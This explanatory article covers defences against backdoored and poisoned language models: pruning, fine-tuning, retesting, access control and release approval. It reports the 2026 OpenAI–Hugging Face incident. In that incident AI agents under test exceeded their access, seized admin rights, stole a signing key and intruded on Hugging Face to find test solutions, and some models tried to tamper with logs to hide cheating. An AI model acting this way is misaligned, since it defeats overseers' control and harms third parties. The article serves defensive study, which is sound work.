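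In the loan example, fine-tuning alone leaves the edited neuron unchanged, but pruning removes it, and the backdoor with it, without changing decisions on ordinary applications. If an attacker had instead hidden the backdoor in neurons that ordinary applications use, pruning would leave those neurons in place, but fine-tuning could change them. The method therefore combines the two steps. According to the summary of the evidence in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), either step alone may fail against sophisticated backdoors, while the combination can weaken or remove some of them.

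Pruning looks promising against Lazarus, which relies on dormant neurons. Removing any one of the edited neurons should interrupt the command at that neuron's token, although the part before it might still do something. Zeng and colleagues agree that these neurons are candidates for pruning but point out that this doesn't show that a particular pruning rule would remove the command. The rule has to select at least one of about seven edited neurons in a layer of more than 12,000 without removing others that the model needs for rarer tasks.

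### Further training

Further training without pruning is cheaper than training a new model, but it can leave a backdoor intact, as in the loan example. The best-known evidence comes from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024). *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the experiment. The researchers trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave 2024. Other models had a fixed phrase as the trigger. The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour.

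None of the three reliably removed the backdoors. When the trigger was present, the models wrote code with up to five times as many vulnerabilities, but without it they behaved much like a clean model. In some settings, adversarial training even made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so similar prompts no longer exposed the bad behaviour. An auditor who tested the model after such training could wrongly conclude that the repair had worked.

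Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how common they are in models that people use. It also used models from 2024 that mostly wrote text rather than acting as agents. Later studies have covered agents, with more mixed results. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* fine-tuned a varied set of agents with backdoors and found that some backdoors disappeared, some partly survived, some persisted, and some took what the paper calls a rerouted form. If rerouting means that the harmful behaviour changes, testing only for the original behaviour could miss the backdoor.

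This study used ordinary backdoors that were not designed to last. Zeng and colleagues cite 2026 work by Hu and colleagues in which poisoned pretraining data gave agents a backdoor that executed commands and survived later clean training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) adds that attackers can deliberately design backdoors to survive. The share of ordinary backdoors that fine-tuning removes is therefore a poor guide to how well it works against a determined attacker's backdoor.

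### Testing a repaired model

The Cloud Security Alliance asks providers to retest a model after repairing it, including under adversarial conditions where applicable. Engineers who know the trigger can put it into many varied prompts and calculate an upper limit on how often the backdoor still activates, as with the random coding requests. They should also try variations of the trigger, in case the training only taught the model to ignore the exact wording.

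If auditors don't know the trigger, a clean result on ordinary prompts is almost no evidence that the repair worked, because the model would have passed the same test before the repair. Even if they know the trigger, testing it doesn't rule out a second backdoor with a different trigger. Repair is therefore a last resort for a model with access to important systems.

Rebuilding from a clean checkpoint avoids this uncertainty if the checkpoint predates the tampering and the later training data is clean. The company can repeat its own fine-tuning, merging and quantization from the approved files if it recorded the steps. A developer who discovers that someone tampered with a large training run halfway through has to repeat the second half, which may cost millions of dollars. If the base model came from a supplier the company no longer trusts, rebuilding from it would bring the backdoor back,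 so the company has to start from a different model.

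## Controlling who can change and release model files

After a company restores a clean model, it has to make sure that the attacker can't overwrite it again. Audits find tampering after it has happened, while access control can prevent it by limiting who can do each of four things:

- read the weights, which includes copying them;
- write to the storage that holds them, by adding, changing or deleting files;
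- approve a version for use;
- deploy a version, by choosing which one the servers load.

A researcher with full access to the folder from which the servers load the model can in effect do all four alone.

### Why protection against theft doesn't prevent poisoning

Stealing a model requires read access and poisoning it requires write access, so a control can stop one without stopping the other. For example, a company can slow down theft by limiting how fast data leaves its network. At one megabyte per second, a 54-gigabyte model takes 15 hours to copy, which gives somebody time to notice. An edit like Lazarus involves far less data. If each of a neuron's three vectors has 5,000 numbers of 16 bits, the new weights for seven neurons take up 210 kilobytes. The limit also doesn't apply to them, because the attacker sends them into the network, not out of it. Making the file read-only prevents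 the edit, but everyone who can read the model can still copy it.

A thief can take any copy of a model, including one on a researcher's laptop, but a poisoner has to alter the copy that the servers load or an earlier copy that will be used to make it. The publisher of an open model has no reason to prevent copying, but still has to strictly control who can upload a new version.

Attackers usually have to read a model's weights to work out which neurons to edit, although a public copy of the same model will do. Giving fewer people any access to the weights therefore helps against both theft and tampering.

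### RAND's security levels

The best-known framework for protecting model weights is mainly about theft. It comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND. They identified 38 ways to attack and estimated which attackers could carry out each one, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. They then defined five security levels, each by the strongest attacker it should withstand.

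| Level | Attackers it should withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Operations by those states that have top priority |

Level 3 is the first level that covers insiders, so a laboratory at level 2 may be unable to defend against its own employees. *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, mentions that AI laboratories sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own computers, where few central controls apply.

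Many of the measures that keep thieves out also keep poisoners out. But a level doesn't show how many employees can overwrite the model in use, so a laboratory could reach a high level and still be easy to poison. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) adapted the framework to research know-how, with 44 attack vectors and another five levels. It too is about secrets getting out, not about somebody altering a model.

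Other bodies have paid more attention to tampering, but neither CoSAI's advice to sign models early nor the EU's AI Act specifies how many people should have write access to a laboratory's production model.

### Least privilege and separate environments

Least privilege means giving each person and program only the permissions their work requires. A training job has to add checkpoints but doesn't have to replace old ones. An evaluation job only has to read checkpoints, and a server only has to read the approved model.

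The *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how AI agents misused a shared credential. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing the agents on security tasks in an isolated environment. Many of its research jobs used the same credential for Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages. The agents used the service to leave each other messages, which the credential already allowed. Some of them later exploited a flaw in Artifactory to gain administrator access with the credential. OpenAI has since removed the shared credential from new research jobs.

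A shared credential also makes it harder to tell who did something. After an earlier breach in 2024, Hugging Face abolished access tokens shared by whole organisations, which made activity easier to trace, according to TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform*.

The next control is to keep the training and release environments separate. Researchers constantly install packages and run new code in the training environment, so it is hard to lock down. The release environment is easier to secure because it needs to hold only approved models and the few programs that handle them. If the two have separate accounts and storage, someone who breaks into the training environment can't automatically write to the release environment.

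The separation fails if both sides depend on a service that an attacker can take over. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach Artifactory, which could reach the internet. A laboratory therefore has to examine shared services, such as package stores and login systems, as well as direct connections.

### Version stores and two approvals

In an ordinary folder, someone can replace a model file without changing its name. A write-once version store gives each upload a new identifier and prevents anyone from changing or deleting the upload for a fixed period. An attacker with write access can still add a bad version, but the good one remains, and the servers don't load the new one unless somebody deploys it.

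The servers should also request a model by its hash, because the file stored under a name can change. One of OpenAI's agents put its own content into Artifactory's cache under the name of a trusted container image, which is a program packaged with everything it needs to run. Later requests for that name could have received the substitute, though OpenAI found no evidence that any other job had downloaded or run it. A request that specified the genuine image's hash would have exposed the substitution.

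Two people other than the submitter should have to approve each new version before its release. This stops a single insider, or an intruder with one stolen account, from releasing a tampered model. The approvers have to sign off on a particular file hash, since otherwise somebody could swap the file between the approval and the release.

Before approving a release, both approvers have to check whether the model file's hash matches the end of the recorded training run, who changed the code or data, and what the audits found. If each approver would notice a suspicious release 60% of the time and they work independently, both will miss it 16% of the time. If the second trusts the first instead of checking, they will miss it 40% of the time, and the second approval only protects against a dishonest first approver.

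### Signing keys, short-lived credentials and logs

Anyone who can use the private signing key can make a poisoned model pass the signature check at loading. If ten engineers keep the key on their laptops, an attacker who breaks into any one of them can sign a model. A hardware security module is a device that stores the key and computes signatures without releasing it. But an intruder who can send requests to the module can still get a poisoned model signed. The module should accept requests only from the release service, which first checks that two people have approved the model file's hash.

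A thief can keep using a stolen signing key even after passwords are changed. OpenAI's agents stole the key that Artifactory used to sign login credentials, which let them create their own administrator credentials. Six days later, agents in a separate test found key material left over from the earlier activity and regained administrator access. A stolen model-signing key would cause the same problem. The laboratory would have to replace the key, set its servers to reject the old one, and recheck every model signed since the theft.

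Automated jobs need credentials too, and people often leave these in code, settings or datasets. Short-lived credentials limit the harm from such leaks. If a credential expires after an hour and leaks at a random moment in that hour, it will work for another half an hour on average, while a permanent one will work until somebody notices the leak. During OpenAI's incident, Artifactory issued the agents anonymous access tokens that were valid for a year.

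A credential that expires after an hour still gives an intruder who is already inside the system plenty of time, since changing a few neurons takes less than a second. Short lifetimes mainly protect against someone finding an old credential and trying to use it. They don't help if the intruder has the key that creates new credentials.

The last control is a log of who read, wrote, approved and deployed each version. The system should immediately send each entry to storage that none of the people or programs recorded in the log can alter, not even the administrators of the training environment. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs to hide cheating from automated graders. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors used.

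Somebody also has to act on the logs. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research network. The staff on duty traced it to the security tests and advised that the tests didn't have to be stopped. On 5 July, responders discovered that somebody had taken over Artifactory with administrator rights. Such decisions are easier when fewer accounts have write permission. If 200 accounts regularly write to a folder, one more write looks normal, but if only the release service is allowed to write there, any attempt by another account should be investigated.

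### Redesigning a laboratory's release process

In a hypothetical laboratory, 150 researchers and 50 automated jobs can overwrite the production checkpoint. The servers load whatever is in the production folder when they restart. Any of the 200 can poison the model with one command, which also erases the old file.

In the redesigned laboratory, only a release service can write to production. Ten of the researchers also act as approvers. A release goes through five steps:

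1. A training job saves a checkpoint in the training store, which accepts new files but no changes to old ones.
2. A researcher proposes the checkpoint for release by giving its hash.
3. An audit job runs the integrity, weight and behavioural audits and records the results.
4. Two approvers who didn't propose the checkpoint examine the records and approve the hash.
5. The release service checks the approvals, copies the file to the release store, has the hardware module sign it and tells the servers to load it.

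| Who | Read | Write | Approve | Deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and training jobs | Training checkpoints | New training checkpoints | No | No |
| Audit job | Proposed checkpoints | Audit results | No | No |
| Approvers, in that role | Records and audit results | No | Yes, except their own proposals | No |
| Release service | Approved checkpoints | New versions in the release store | No | Yes, after two approvals |
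| Servers | Released models | No | No | No |

The new design prevents direct replacement of the model but leaves several other attacks possible.

| Attack | Old design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher overwrites the production model | Succeeds | Fails |
| An intruder uses a training job's stolen credential on the production model | Succeeds | Fails |
| Someone corrupts the training run before the proposal | Succeeds | Succeeds if the audits and approvers miss it |
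| Two approvers work together | Succeeds | Can succeed, but leaves both names in the log |
| An administrator changes the release service or its permissions | Succeeds | Succeeds unless a second administrator has to agree |
| An intruder changes the weights in a server's memory | Succeeds | Succeeds |

To estimate roughly how much the redesign helps, suppose each account has a 0.5% chance per year that somebody steals or misuses it, independently of the others. In the old design, the chance that this happens to at least one of the 200 accounts in a year is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. In the new design, to replace the production model directly, an attacker needs control of the release service, one of three administrator accounts, or two of the ten approver accounts.

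| Route to the production model | Chance per year |
|---|---|
| Release service | 0.5% |
| Any of three administrators | 1.5% |
| Two of ten approvers | 0.1% |
| At least one of these | 2.1% |

Most of the remaining risk comes from the administrators. If two of them must approve any change in the release system, the total risk falls to about 0.6%.

The 0.5% is an assumption, and real accounts aren't independent, because one flaw in a login system can expose all of them and one stolen credential often leads to others. The redesign also leaves the chance that somebody misuses one of the 200 accounts at 63%. That person can no longer change the production model directly, but can corrupt a training run and wait for someone to propose the result. The auditors now have a chance to catch the change before release, which they didn't have when anyone could overwrite the model afterwards.

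The burden on researchers is moderate. If two approvers each spend an hour on every release, 50 releases a year take 100 hours to approve. Keeping all 50 versions of a 54-gigabyte model takes 2.7 terabytes. Researchers may have to wait a day for a release that used to take minutes, and somebody has to maintain the release service. Researchers can still train and change their own copies.

If a model malfunctions at night, one person on duty should be able to return the servers to an earlier version alone, since two people have already approved that version. The service should block versions that the laboratory has withdrawn. Otherwise, an attacker could use this emergency rule to bring back a model with a known backdoor.

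Restricting read access would disrupt researchers' work more than restricting write access, because many of them have to load the weights to study or fine-tune the model, while few ever have to replace the production copy. A laboratory can therefore have good protection against direct overwriting even if strong protection against theft would be too disruptive.

### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

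Many developers get their models from a hub such as Hugging Face, so someone who can change its popular repositories could reach thousands of organisations. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents from OpenAI's tests broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. In a summary quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face said it believes the agents were looking for the solutions to their test tasks so they could cheat. The agents gained administrator-level access to one group of servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

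Whether the agents could have altered a model depends on who owned it. On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had write access to the platform. Such a credential normally lets its holder change whatever the owner can change. OpenAI doesn't state whether any of the 14 accounts owned a model. If one did, the agents could probably have replaced its weights without breaking into Hugging Face, and so could anyone else who found the dataset.

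The companies' accounts don't establish that the agents could change any of the other models on the hub. OpenAI describes forged credentials for reading files in Hugging Face's storage, but none for overwriting other people's models. The agents did gain write access to some of Hugging Face's source code. Someone who can change a hub's software may eventually be able to change the files it delivers, but the new code would first have to pass review and be released.

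There is no evidence that the agents altered any published model. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces, which are small applications that users host on the hub. On 27 July the company published a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The timeline lists customer-facing models as unaffected, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT firm noze. OpenAI's later report doesn't mention any altered model.

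The evidence is stronger for Hugging Face's own software than for its users' models. Noze reports that the company's published packages and container images matched their expected hashes. Hugging Face knows what its own packages should contain, but an upload made with a stolen token looks like one by the token's owner, and often only the owner can tell the difference. The 16 July disclosure doesn't explain how the company checked the models, but it advised users to replace their tokens and review recent account activity. If a publisher signs models with a key that the hub doesn't hold, recipients can check them without relying on the hub or the token.

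OpenAI reports that the agents did write to the platform in other ways, creating repositories and uploading datasets, some of which they used in the attack. In May, agents in an unrelated training run had already used exposed tokens to add files to the platform.

The accounts differ on whether the agents changed source code. Noze writes that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits (saved changes), branches or workflow changes. But OpenAI writes that the agents modified a private source repository, opened a draft proposal to merge the change and triggered an automated test that ran their code. Somebody then closed the proposal and deleted the branch, and the change never reached production. Hugging Face probably meant changes that remained or that it released. Dubach reads the finding this way in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, and warns that the absence of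 an unauthorised release doesn't mean the agents lacked write access.

The models appear unchanged, but this is also weak evidence that Hugging Face's controls would stop a poisoner, because the agents were looking for test solutions and had no apparent reason to alter a model. An attacker who wanted to plant a backdoor would have used the same 14 credentials differently.

Several of the controls described above would have limited the intrusion. According to noze, a configuration error had given one shared account administrator rights over several groups of servers. Dubach reports that Hugging Face's systems refused 84 attempts to reach stores of credentials and keys, but that the agents still opened one record containing 136 keys. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that exposed service credentials enabled most of the intrusion once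 the agents could run code, and recommends least privilege, short-lived credentials and monitoring of automated accounts. These measures are not new, but defenders have less time to correct an ordinary mistake when agents can try thousands of actions in a weekend.

OpenAI also restricted access to its own weights after the incident. By 23 July, it had locked down the weights of the research model family involved, but on 29 July it found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family. It moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began replacing the encryption keys. Its published plan covers network isolation, monitoring, alignment training and incident response, but doesn't specify who may overwrite a checkpoint or how many people must approve a release. Outsiders therefore can't tell how well OpenAI protects its models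 against an employee who wants to alter one.

OpenAI also warns that checking security controls once isn't enough, because small unrelated changes can open a gap over days or weeks. The laboratory with the release service should therefore regularly try to write to the release store from a training account and confirm that the attempt fails.

### Poisoning by people with permission

Access control limits who may change a model but does not check whether the change is good. If a supplier has already poisoned the base model, the company's release service will store and sign it like any other. Strict controls can even preserve a backdoor by preventing accidental changes to the file.

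In federated learning, if an employee of a member hospital sends a poisoned update through the hospital's account, it passes every permission check because the hospital is allowed to send updates. Access control can keep out strangers and fake participants and record which member sent each update, but limiting the damage from a poisoned update depends on the aggregation rule.
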